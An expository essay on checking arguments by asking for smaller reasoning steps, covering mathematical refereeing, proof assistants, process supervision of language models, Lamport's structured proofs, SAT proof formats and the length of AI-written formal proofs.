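# Asking for smaller reasoning steps when a step cannot be checked

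## What it means to ask for smaller steps

When a reasoning step is too hard to check, people often split it into smaller ones. A reader who cannot see why one line follows from the last asks the author for the steps in between and checks those instead. Mathematicians do this when they review each other's papers, and anyone who uses a proof-checking program has to supply steps small enough for it to check. More recently, AI researchers have trained models on human judgements of individual reasoning steps, partly in the hope of getting reasoning that people can follow.

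The *prover* is the person or AI system that produces the argument. The *checker* is the person, model or program that has to accept or reject it with limited time and skill. A *step* is a move from claims already accepted to a new claim that the prover presents as a single unit for checking. A *coarse step* is one that a given checker cannot verify as it stands, and an *expansion* is the chain or tree of smaller steps that the prover offers in its place. *Granularity* is how much reasoning each step contains.

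The words "a given checker" matter because a line that stops a student may be trivial to a professor. The mathematician Boas joked that anything Bohnenblust called obvious was obvious, while anything von Neumann called obvious could be proved by a genius in three months.

### Referees, proof assistants and language models

The referee of a journal article is probably the most familiar checker. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 95 people who edit or publish mathematics journals. They estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, and many said they would not read it line by line. Referees look for the outline of the proof, read the turning points closely and examine anything suspicious. They rarely find outright mistakes. More often, they find a passage impossible to follow and ask the author to fill the gap. Authors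 often succeed, but occasionally they try and then withdraw the paper.

Many of these gaps are deliberate. A proof with every detail written down would be too long for anyone to take in, so authors leave out what they regard as routine. But a false step can look just like a routine omission. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) discusses the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between gaps left on purpose and gaps where the conclusion does not follow in the way the author had in mind. A checker can find out which kind a gap is by asking for an expansion.

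In the summer of 1993 Nick Katz, a referee for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, worked through his assigned section of the manuscript with a colleague, Luc Illusie. They emailed Wiles whenever they could not follow a line. According to Nautilus, Wiles would send back a fix, until in late August one explanation failed to satisfy them. Wiles looked again and found a real gap. He needed about another year, and Richard Taylor's help, to get around it.

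With a proof assistant, a program checks the proof. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) defines a *formal proof* as a finite sequence of sentences in a fixed formal language, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier sentences. It adds that a computer can check every use of a rule. Most mathematicians never write such a proof. According to the paper, someone who accepts an ordinary proof trusts that it could, in principle, be expanded into a formal one.

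A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, is interactive software for writing and checking formal proofs. The user prepares a proof script, which the computer verifies from the basic rules of logic and the axioms (Hales, *Developments in Formal Proofs*, 2014). *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) explains one such system, HOL Light, which has only ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. The computer generates the individual inferences from the script, and where it cannot, the user has to supply more detail. A shared library of earlier proofs keeps the work manageable, since a step can cite a theorem without proving it again. A bug matters much more in the kernel, the part of the program that applies the rules, than elsewhere in the software. The kernel is small, perhaps a few thousand lines of code according to *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?*, and sometimes a few hundred.

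Language models provide a third kind of prover-checker pair, in which the checking happens during training. A model solving a mathematics problem typically writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. *Outcome supervision* trains the model on a judgement of the final answer only, while *process supervision* trains it on judgements of the individual steps. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a five-step solution with a logical error in step three. Outcome supervision may give the whole solution a bad mark without indicating where the error is. Process supervision gives feedback on every step, so it can mark step three as wrong.

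A second weakness of outcome supervision is that it rewards wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens on grade-school problems. Among models rewarded directly for correct final answers, without training on worked solutions, the best still made at least one wrong step in 12.4 per cent of its correct answers. The best process-based method reduced this to 3.8 per cent. Both figures are rough because the human raters disagreed a good deal, but the direction of the difference seems clear. The two approaches barely differed in the accuracy of their final answers.

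*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000. The researchers used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores individual reasoning steps. A whole solution's score was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 95 per cent each gave about 60 per cent. When the model chose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems, clearly beating a reward model trained on final answers. The two training sets differed in size and make-up, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, and process supervision again did better.

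The labellers were told to approve a step only if it was correct and reasonable in context and contained only computations "that can be verified easily". Every other step counted as negative, so a correct step that was too large to check got the same label as a wrong one. A reward model trained on such labels should favour solutions that are both correct and written in small steps, which has the same effect as always asking for smaller steps.

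Later work has questioned how much process supervision adds. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This weakens the case for using process supervision to get better answers, but has little bearing on the other reason for using it, which is that someone has looked at the reasoning. Step labels also remain expensive, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they are hard to define when the correctness of an intermediate step is ambiguous. This is more likely to be a problem outside mathematics, where Ought's *Factored Cognition* applies the same idea to general reasoning tasks.

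### An example with odd squares

Suppose an argument contains the line "n is odd, so 8 divides n² − 1". The line is true, but a checker who has not met it before may not see why. Trying a few numbers is encouraging (3 gives 8, 5 gives 24, 7 gives 48) and proves nothing about the rest. So the checker asks for an expansion, and the prover writes:

1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
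2. Then n² − 1 = (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. Since k and k + 1 are consecutive, one of them is even, so k(k + 1) is even.
4. Four times an even number is a multiple of 8, so 8 divides n² − 1.

Each line needs only school algebra. The prover had already written n as 2k + 1 and identified the two consecutive numbers, so the checker only had to make four small judgements.

The claim becomes false if we change it to "n is odd, so 16 divides n² − 1". Spot checks may miss this, since 7 gives 48 and 9 gives 80, both multiples of 16. If the checker asks for an expansion, the prover can repeat steps 1 and 2, which are still true. But to get from 4k(k + 1) to a multiple of 16, the prover needs a new step 3, that 4 divides k(k + 1). The earlier reasoning shows only that 2 divides it. Step 3 fails when k = 1, because k(k + 1) is then 2. This is the case n = 3, where n² − 1 = 8. The checker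 can therefore identify step 3 as the error and give n = 3 as a counterexample.

When a step in an expansion fails, the original claim may still be true. Here the case k = 1 refutes the claim because it also makes the original statement false. Other failures show only that one argument for the claim doesn't work, and another might, as one did for Wiles. The fault may also lie in the expansion itself. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) describes a project in which AI agents turned a paper in quantum complexity theory into a formal proof. When an agent or reviewer suspected a mismatch with the paper, the project's rules required a note that isolated the step and gave either a counterexample or a minimal form of the claim that someone could try to falsify. The project produced 25 such notes. Two led to added or tightened hypotheses in the paper's main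 theorem. In three others, the problem turned out to be in the formal version, and the paper's statements stood.

### Accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones

A checker can accept a bad step or reject a good one. Either error is easy to avoid alone, since a checker who rejects everything never accepts a bad step. Any claim that a method improves checking therefore needs both error rates to support it. Describing the errors in plain words also helps, because "false positive" and "false negative" swap meanings depending on whether the checker is looking for valid proofs or for flaws.

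*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports both errors, accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones, for a similar method in which the checker writes the smaller steps itself. An AI agent tries to write out each step of a proof in finer detail, splits any step that is too coarse, and treats a step it cannot expand as suspect. Sun tested this on 11 valid and 10 invalid research-level proofs. Averaged over three runs, a model that read each proof as a whole (GPT-5.4) accepted 2.33 of the invalid proofs and rejected 2.67 of the valid ones. The agent accepted none of the invalid proofs and rejected three valid ones.

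That looks like a gain against bad proofs, but a simpler method got the same number right overall, 18 of 21. When the agent's underlying model read the proofs one sentence at a time, without having to expand anything, it accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones. The demand for expansions seems to have replaced a wrong acceptance with a wrong rejection, though with numbers this small even that is uncertain. Sun also found that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, and suspects that its training had included public discussion of these problems.

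Two of the agent's three mistaken rejections concerned the same problem. The proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix, and the agent objected because those entries can be zero by definition. Specialists, the intended readers, assume without stating it that the entries are positive for the matrices that normally arise in this setting. They would have accepted the step, but it was too coarse for the agent because it left out that assumption.

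How strict a checker should be is partly a choice, and people who build AI graders have to write that choice into the instructions. Under one prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a divisibility claim without intermediate steps counts as a gap in justification, and this would include the line about odd squares. Under the grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a proof may skip routine algebra that a competent reader can fill in mechanically. A gap counts against the proof only if such a reader cannot fill it and the rest of the proof depends on that step, so the line about odd squares would presumably pass.

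### The proposal as an argument

The proposal is that a checker who meets a coarse step should ask for an expansion, ask again wherever a piece is still too coarse, and accept the original step only if every piece passes. For this to restore the ability to check, four things have to be true:

1. Every valid coarse step can be replaced by steps the checker can verify.
2. The replacement is short enough to check.
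3. Whoever writes it divides it where the checker needs it divided.
4. If every small step passes, the original step is sound.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, a prover with a valid coarse step can get it accepted. Premise 4 guards against accepting an invalid one. All four hold for the line about odd squares when the checker knows some algebra, which is why that example feels easy.

Premise 1 is false if some sound judgement cannot be broken into pieces that this checker can assess. Premise 2 is false if an expansion exists but even the shortest one is too long for the checker to read in the time available. Premise 3 is false if the prover, through carelessness or on purpose, spells out the easy parts at length and leaves the hard part in one piece. Premise 4 is false if the checker can pass every piece when one of them contains an error, or if the pieces are all correct but together establish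 something other than the original step.

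## When a step is small enough to check

Asking for smaller steps only helps if the checker will stop asking at some point. People use at least three standards for when to stop, often without saying which. The strictest requires each step to be a single application of a formal rule. Readers of ordinary proofs usually stop when a step is obvious to them. Users of proof assistants often stop when a program can fill in the missing reasoning by a limited search.

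Only the formal-rule standard does not depend on the checker's talent or background. For example, *modus ponens* lets you infer Q from P and "if P then Q". You only have to compare symbols to decide whether a line has that form, so a student, a professor and a short program should all get the same answer if they use the same list of rules.

How obvious a step is depends heavily on the reader's background. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls an inference *immediate* for someone who can see that it is valid without intermediate steps. His example is the step from "a² is even" to "a is even" in a textbook proof that √2 is irrational. A first-year student may have to stop and prove it, but if the book had already proved it as a lemma, she could recognise the step as a case of the lemma and read on. In Hamami's model of mathematical training, students begin with a few axioms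 and some basic logic. Whenever they derive a conclusion from some premises, they may keep the derivation as a new rule and apply it in a single step. After some years of this, a trained mathematician can take very large steps at a glance.

An article in CMS Notes, published by the Canadian Mathematical Society, counts a step as rigorous if it would convince the mathematician's "universal audience", meaning reasonable people in general. This standard would exclude a step that only the author finds obvious. But each mathematician has to imagine this audience from past experience, and two mathematicians may imagine it differently.

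The search standard depends on the software. Litterick, Vernitski and Woods (2026) describe several of Lean's search tools in *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software*. One, simp, rewrites expressions using a stored list of simplification rules. Another, linarith, settles many questions about linear inequalities but is powerful only within that range. A third, aesop, searches through possible proofs using rules of thumb. In their experience, these tools mostly helped with obstacles that Lean itself creates, and much less with the mathematics.

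They also give an example in which the same claim needs very different amounts of detail. The claim is that if a sequence of numbers never decreases, neither does any subsequence of it. The researchers first wrote their own definition of an increasing sequence and estimated that a proof from it would take dozens of lines. The claim and Lean's basic rules stayed the same when they switched to a definition from Lean's library, but the proof took only two lines because the library already contained a general lemma that covered the case.

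### The Tortoise's objection

A checker could also refuse to stop at all. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a short comic dialogue about what happens then. The Tortoise takes two claims and a conclusion from the first proposition in Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
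- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to imagine a reader who accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and then offers to play that reader. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles writes it down.

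Achilles now has three premises and expects to get Z. But the Tortoise points out that someone might accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows. So Achilles writes down D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, and asks why it should accept Z. Achilles replies that logic would force it to. The Tortoise says that anything logic tells it is worth writing down, and they add E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles has almost filled his notebook. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

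Each time the Tortoise asks why the conclusion follows, Achilles supplies the reason as another premise, and the Tortoise can then ask the same question about the longer list. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that nobody published a reply to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers have discussed it a great deal since. The usual lesson, which the commentary *Carroll's Paradox* also draws, is that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. Accepting a rule means being prepared to act on it, so a checker who accepts modus ponens as a rule moves from A, B and C to Z without asking for D.

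This is a good argument against demanding a justification for every inference, but a much weaker one against asking for detail. The Tortoise's premises grow like the distances on the race-course it describes at the start of the dialogue, each longer than the one before. D contains everything in C and more, yet the step from the premises to Z never gets any easier. In the expansion of the line about odd squares, by contrast, each new step was easier to follow than the original.

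Euclid's proof has a real gap, but not at the step the Tortoise questions. To build the triangle, Euclid draws two circles and uses a point where they cross. None of his axioms guarantees that they cross, but readers could see it in the diagram. A modern reader who asked for the missing step would find an unstated assumption. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* uses such reasoning from diagrams to show how standards change. It was acceptable in Euclid's practice, but mathematicians now regard it as leaving gaps.

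### Lamport's structured proofs

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wanted proofs in which readers could choose how much detail to see. In *How to Write a Proof* (Lamport, 1993), he sets out a proof as a numbered outline. His main example is the irrationality of √2. Suppose that r is a fraction and r² = 2. The top level then has four steps:

1. Choose whole numbers m and n, with no common factor, such that r = m/n.
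2. 2 divides m.
3. 2 divides n.
4. This contradicts step 1, which completes the proof.

A reader who accepts step 1 can skip to step 2, and one who doubts it can read its proof in steps 1.1 to 1.5. These start from any fraction p/q equal to r and divide p and q by their greatest common divisor to get m and n. Step 1.4, which states that m and n have no common factor, has its own proof in steps 1.4.1 to 1.4.3. Lamport's proofs often go more than six levels deep, so he shortens a label such as 3.1.1.1.2 to ⟨5⟩2, meaning the second step in a level-five proof. The short label is unambiguous because only one step with that label can be cited at any point in the argument.

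His rule for stopping is to expand until the lowest-level statements are obvious, and then go one level further. False steps commonly look obvious too, and the extra level guards against this. It makes the writer check at least once whether a step that feels obvious is true.

The sequel, *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011), bases the amount of detail on the proof's purpose. If the proof is meant to convince someone else, the right amount depends on how much that reader knows. Authors checking a result for themselves should add detail wherever they have the slightest doubt. Lamport suggests imagining a curious child beside you who asks "Why?" after every assertion.

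Lamport tries this on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*, which shows that a function with a positive derivative on an interval is increasing there. The proof applies the Mean Value Theorem, which requires the function to be continuous, so the child asks why it is. It is continuous because it is differentiable, but Spivak's proof doesn't cite the theorem for this, which appears 36 pages earlier. Lamport also finds that the proof doesn't explain why its last line establishes the result. A mathematician would fill in both points without noticing, but the beginners Spivak was writing for might not.

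Lamport found an error in a proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about comparing the sizes of infinite sets, in John Kelley's well-known topology textbook. While preparing a class, he expanded Kelley's half-page proof to five pages before realising that it was wrong. About twenty years later he wanted to use the proof as an example but could not find the mistake. He reread it many times, and it seemed obviously correct. When he began rewriting it as a structured proof, he found the error within minutes.

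He and Martín Abadi also rewrote the proofs for one of their joint papers in this style and found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were true. In their next collaboration, they repeatedly sketched a convincing proof on the blackboard, then discovered that the claim was false when they tried to structure the proof.

These are one enthusiast's anecdotes, without a count of how many errors other methods would have found. The Kelley case is better evidence than most because Lamport had just failed to find the error by rereading, though he had some reason to think there was one. The method also has to be applied carefully. Another mathematician wrote out Kelley's proof in structured form by hand and missed the mistake, then found it while typing the proof up to send to Lamport.

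Referees have disagreed about Lamport's long proofs. One found them tedious and complained that they did not separate trivial manipulations from the surprising parts. Another, whom the editor had asked specifically to read the proofs, thought the hierarchy might be the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable. Both reactions seem reasonable, since readers can use a numbered outline to skip details but can't see from it which details matter.

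### Are gaps a defect?

Lamport thinks a mathematician should be able to keep answering "Why?" down to the axioms. Many mathematicians hold a version of this. On what Hamami calls the *standard view*, an ordinary proof is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one, and its gaps are then harmless abbreviations. The philosopher Jody Azzouni defends a related view, on which an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation but, as Hamami notes, is not a sketch or abbreviation of it.

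Hamami's argument for the standard view goes through four levels of detail:

1. The proof as published.
2. A version in which every inference is immediate to a trained reader.
3. A version that uses only the axioms and basic logic with which students begin.
4. A formal proof.

A reader gets from level 1 to level 2 by filling in steps while checking. To reach level 3, they replace each rule learned in training with the derivation that justified it. This process ends because training began with a fixed stock of rules. The last translation replaces the starting axioms and rules with their formal counterparts, which proof assistants can already largely do. If Hamami is right about how readers check proofs, every proof they could verify in this way has a formal version. His account also avoids Carroll's regress, since the starting rules need no further justification.

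John Alan Robinson, a pioneer of automated theorem proving, objected that formalising a proof is often surprisingly hard and takes ingenuity. Hamami replies that "routine" here means mechanical, and a mechanical procedure can be very hard to carry out. In an earlier paper, however, he had written that formalisation was almost never routine and that the idea of a routine translation had no clear meaning. His later definition gives it one, but only by assuming that readers all use the same procedures to fill gaps. Hamami accepts that studies of how mathematicians judge proofs could show this to be wrong.

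Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, argues that ordinary proofs depend on their content as well as their logical form. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the fact that no whole number greater than 1 divides both n and n + 1, which doesn't follow from logic alone. Hamami answers that a trained reader can have rules that apply only to whole numbers. This seems right for that example, but it leaves open whether every such inference comes from a rule that someone could write down.

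Don Fallis's *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003) describes deliberate omissions, arguments that don't work, and gaps he calls *untraversed*. An author leaves an untraversed gap by not trying to verify directly that every line follows from earlier lines by a basic inference. The author may have good reasons to believe that the steps exist, but has not gone through them. Fallis treats untraversed gaps as a normal part of mathematics.

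Hamami and Fallis agree about many omissions. Hamami allows an author to leave out steps that colleagues could supply from shared knowledge in a reasonable time, but not the proof of a lemma that would take a typical reader several days. They disagree about untraversed gaps. On Hamami's account, a reader must fill such a gap before judging the proof rigorous, but Fallis points out that mathematicians often accept proofs with gaps that no one has filled.

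It matters a good deal to a checker whether the missing steps already exist. If the author worked them out and omitted them to save space, expanding the proof takes little more than writing them down. If nobody has worked them out, the author has to do new mathematics and may discover that the argument fails. *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020) concludes from interviews with mathematicians that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain intentional kinds reach print. This offers some protection, but only against gaps that referees choose to examine.

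### One refutation at two granularities

Software that solves logic puzzles offers a case where people can set the size of a step exactly. A *SAT solver* is a program that looks for a way to make a list of conditions true together. Each condition, or *clause*, is a set of alternatives joined by "or". Here are four:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b
4. not a or not b

One clause fails whatever truth values we give a and b. A solver that reports this should supply a proof, since solvers are complicated programs that sometimes have bugs.

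One proof uses a single formal rule, *resolution*. The rule takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and combines them without that variable. Clauses 1 and 2 combine to give b by dropping a, and clauses 3 and 4 combine to give "not b". The third and final step derives a contradiction from b and "not b".

DRAT, a standard format for such proofs, allows larger steps. The solver lists the clauses it has learned without recording where they came from. Here it can list only "b" and then the empty clause, which has no alternatives left and stands for a contradiction.

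To check "b", the program supposes that b is false. It then looks for a clause in which every alternative but one is false, because the remaining alternative must be true. Clause 1 forces a to be true. But then both alternatives in clause 2 are false, so b must be true. The program adds "b" to the list as clause 5. To check the empty clause, it starts with b true. Clause 3 forces a to be true, and clause 4 then fails.

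This search is called *unit propagation*. It always ends, because each round either fixes another variable or stops, but it can fail on a valid step. If the solver had listed only the empty clause, the step would be valid, because the four original clauses contradict each other. But each of those clauses has two open alternatives, so the search could not start and the checker would reject the proof. Adding the one line "b" fixes this.

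LRAT is a more detailed format, in which the prover also names the clauses that the checker needs, in order. The two proofs look like this when the files write a as 1 and b as 2, with 0 marking the end of each list:

| New clause | DRAT line | LRAT line | What the LRAT line adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2 0 | 5 2 0 1 2 0 | This is clause 5; use clauses 1 and 2 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 | This is clause 6; use clauses 5, 3 and 4 |

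The LRAT proof takes twelve numbers where the DRAT proof takes three, but the checker no longer has to search. It looks up each named clause and rejects the proof unless the clause forces a value or fails. This saves almost no work with four clauses, but an industrial problem may have millions. Both formats also allow some steps that do not follow from the earlier clauses but cannot turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. LRAT proofs list extra clauses to justify these steps.

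A separate program can produce the longer version from the solver's DRAT proof by carrying out the searches once and recording the clauses it used. Nobody has to trust that program, because the LRAT checker will reject any wrong reference. The checker can then be simple enough for people to prove its code correct.

Published proofs of this kind can be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which concerns colouring whole numbers, with a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. They also released a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others could reconstruct the proof. The following year Heule published a two-petabyte proof for a related colouring problem, Schur Number Five, and certified it with a formally verified checker. Florian Pollitt, Mathias Fleury and Armin Biere reported in 2023 that checking a DRAT proof often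 takes longer than solving the original problem. They modified a leading solver, CaDiCaL, to write LRAT proofs directly, and checking those proofs took less time than finding them.

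## What the extra length costs

An LRAT proof is longer than its DRAT version, but a program can check it faster. People read more slowly than programs, and every added line takes them time and gives them another chance to make a mistake. Smaller steps therefore help only if the argument doesn't grow too much and the checker judges the smaller steps more reliably.

### The de Bruijn factor

The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, one of the first formal languages for mathematics. After people had translated ordinary mathematics into it, he reported that the text grew by a "loss factor" of "something like 10 or 20", but that this factor "does not increase if we go further in the book". He expected better abbreviations to reduce it.

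For a checker, it matters a great deal that the loss is constant, even if it is large. A book twice as long then has a formal version twice as long, and the last chapter expands no more than the first because later chapters can cite what earlier ones have proved. Without such citations, some proofs grow exponentially or worse.

Wiedijk (2012), in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, turned the remark into a measurement. The *de Bruijn factor* is the size of a formal text divided by the size of the informal text it translates. The informal text is a TeX file, the format mathematicians usually use for papers. Wiedijk compresses both files before comparing their sizes, which reduces the effect of long variable names and blank space.

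Wiedijk's page lists ten formalisations of nine texts. Six of the factors lie between 3.1 and 4.1, including 3.7 for the Automath version of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis. A page about orderings of multisets has a factor of 1.1 in one system and 1.3 in another. The lowest factor is 0.44, for a page of number theory, and the highest is 8.8, for a page of topology.

Wiedijk suggests that the expansion factor ends up around four because people choose texts whose difficulty suits their system, so it may not hold for ordinary mathematics in general. A checker who has to handle whatever argument arrives may face a much larger factor.

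The factor can also fall below 1. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson, 2026) formalises a one-page proof. A collection of sets is *union-closed* if combining any two of its sets gives a set in the collection. The conjecture says that in every finite union-closed collection, except the one containing only the empty set, some element belongs to at least half of the sets. The formal proof of the main theorem took 100 lines, and after compression the whole formal text was slightly smaller than the original paper. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson describe a factor of 4 as more typical and 10 as not unusual.

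They give two reasons. The first is that they had already built a library for an earlier project about *sumsets*, which the proof relies on. A sumset is formed by adding every element of one set to every element of another. The second is the good automation provided by Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a goal to automatic theorem provers. One of the proof's key identities needed only one line of justification, telling Isabelle to work from the definitions.

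The lengths of the two texts are not strictly comparable because each contains material that the other lacks. The paper includes a literature review and a bibliography, while the formal version spends about 53 lines on an argument that the paper leaves out.

The factor measures how much a person has to write for this proof, given what the library and the software already supply. There can still be a lot of reasoning to check when the factor is low, because Isabelle carries out all the inferences and someone had to write the library. For a human checker, background knowledge serves the same purpose as the library.

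### Uneven growth within a project

A factor for a whole text can hide large differences between its parts. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used a team of AI agents to formalise a theorem from quantum physics in Lean. The theorem is about *matrix-product states*, which describe a chain of quantum particles using a small set of matrices. It says that two sets of matrices in a certain standard form describe the same states, for chains of every length, exactly when a change of coordinates turns one set into the other.

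The agents also wrote a *blueprint*, a human-readable version of the mathematics with links to the Lean code. The algebraic parts grew modestly. At chapter level, about 240 lines of blueprint mathematics became about 650 lines of Lean, and one classical theorem with a four-line proof took 40 lines. Other steps grew far more:

| Step in the written mathematics | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Citing the Perron–Frobenius theorem | more than 150 |
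| Showing that the change of coordinates can be reversed | more than 200 |
| Generating all matrices from a given set, using Burnside's theorem | more than 400 |
| Separating the blocks that make up a state | more than 800 |

These are uncompressed line counts, so their ratios are not de Bruijn factors. But they show that the length of a step is a poor predictor of the length of its expansion. Someone who asks about a brief citation may get more than a hundred lines back.

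Much of the extra length comes from gaps in Mathlib, Lean's main library. In a paper, a physicist can cite the Perron–Frobenius theorem to get a unique positive fixed point for a certain kind of map. Mathlib had no suitable version, so the agents had to prove that the fixed point exists, is positive and is unique. They also had to work around the absence of Burnside's theorem and three other standard results. Most of this work won't need repeating, since the next project can cite what this one proved.

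The argument that separates the blocks is long for a different reason. Its formal proof must compare the states at finite lengths, show that certain families of them are linearly independent, and track the numerical weights attached to repeated blocks. A better library might shorten some of this, but the original step seems to have contained a lot of reasoning.

The core of the project came to about 62,000 lines. Lean checked the proofs, but Lu and colleagues considered it impractical for a person to audit them all, so the human supervisor reviewed the roughly 150-page blueprint in six rounds.

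Smaller steps can also reduce the total work. By default, Lean limits a single proof to 200,000 internal steps. One proof in the project needed 1,600,000. When the agents split it into smaller lemmas with named intermediate results, the count fell to 250,000.

### The length of AI-written proofs

AI systems can now write formal proofs faster than people can tidy them. One example is the sphere-packing problem, which is to find how densely equal balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016, and soon afterwards she and four colleagues solved it for 24. In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system built by Math, Inc., completed a human team's unfinished formal proof of the eight-dimensional result. It then formalised the 24-dimensional result in two weeks.

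The published line counts differ because they cover different work. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) counts only the eight-dimensional project, which Gauss expanded from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days. A clean-up then reduced it to 60,000. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* gives totals for both dimensions. It reports that the code grew from 70,000 lines to a peak of 500,000, and that a clean-up reduced it to about 200,000.

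The final figures roughly agree. According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, the 24-dimensional proof came to about 120,000 lines. Adding the 60,000 to 80,000 lines for eight dimensions gives 180,000 to 200,000. Math, Inc. doesn't explain its starting figure of 70,000, but it presumably includes the finished eight-dimensional proof, since the human team had only about 20,000 lines before Gauss's five-day run.

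Much of the original length was avoidable, since the clean-ups removed a quarter of the eight-dimensional code and more than half of the combined total. Hariharan and colleagues found it easier to generate the proof than to reduce it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Gauss often repeated the same local pattern where a person would have written one reusable lemma. Some of its steps would have been too small for a human reader, such as proofs of trivial facts like 4 = 2 + 2 and of special cases of results already in mathlib. Others would have been too large, such as complicated single proofs that ran to hundreds of lines.

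Other AI-written libraries share some of these features. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares four of them with mathlib and two other human-written libraries. It counts a library as human-written if people reviewed every contribution, even if AI drafted some of it. An *inline claim* is an intermediate fact that a proof establishes for its own use, so no other theorem can cite it. The average number of inline claims in a theorem's proof ranged from 0.21 to 0.64 across the human-written libraries and from 0.81 to 3.22 across the AI-written ones. The median proof was 10 to 17 tokens (words or symbols of code) long in the human-written libraries and 22 to 49 in the AI-written ones.

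Two of these libraries cover theoretical computer science, so comparing them removes most of the difference in subject matter, though they still differ in size and purpose. The human-written CSLib has 0.31 inline claims per theorem and a median proof of 12 tokens. CSLib Frontier, which AI systems wrote on top of CSLib, has 1.61 inline claims per theorem and a median proof of 34 tokens.

Purpose could explain much of the difference in inline claims. The mathlib community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review to much the same standards as the library. These proofs have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, well within the AI range. A person or AI system proving a single result has less reason to turn each intermediate fact into a lemma for others to use.

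### Intermediate claims that save no space

Only some intermediate claims make a proof longer. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured which ones do. Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics against the same version of mathlib as two human research projects and three smaller AI-written collections, including one on sphere packing. The measurements used *proof terms*, the complete derivations that Lean builds from what the author typed.

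Suppose a proof must show that a ≤ c + 1, given that a ≤ b and b ≤ c. It might first prove the intermediate claim that a ≤ c, then use it to finish. Because the proof uses this claim only once, an author could move its reasoning to where it is needed, which would make the proof term slightly shorter. If the proof used the claim several times, removing it would mean repeating the reasoning at each use.

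Aryal counts a claim as saving space when (u − 1)p > u + 1, where p is the size of the claim's own proof and u is the number of times the larger proof uses the claim. With p = 10 and u = 3, the left side is 20 and the right side is 4, so naming the claim saves space. A claim used only once never meets this condition, because the left side is 0.

By this standard, 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent of mathlib's. Aryal considered only proofs with at least ten steps.

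Aryal also measured the savings that each proof's author missed, by removing all the intermediate claims from the proof and searching the result for repeated pieces. Let S be the size of the proof without any claims, A its size with only the author's claims that save space, and G its size when a program names every repeated piece worth naming. The author has then achieved log(S/A) / log(S/G) of the available compression. If S is 400, A is 200 and G is 100, that fraction is one half. For a whole collection, Aryal sums each logarithm over all the proofs before dividing.

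| Measurement by Aryal | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI | AI-written sphere packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs made larger by their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| The same, in proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

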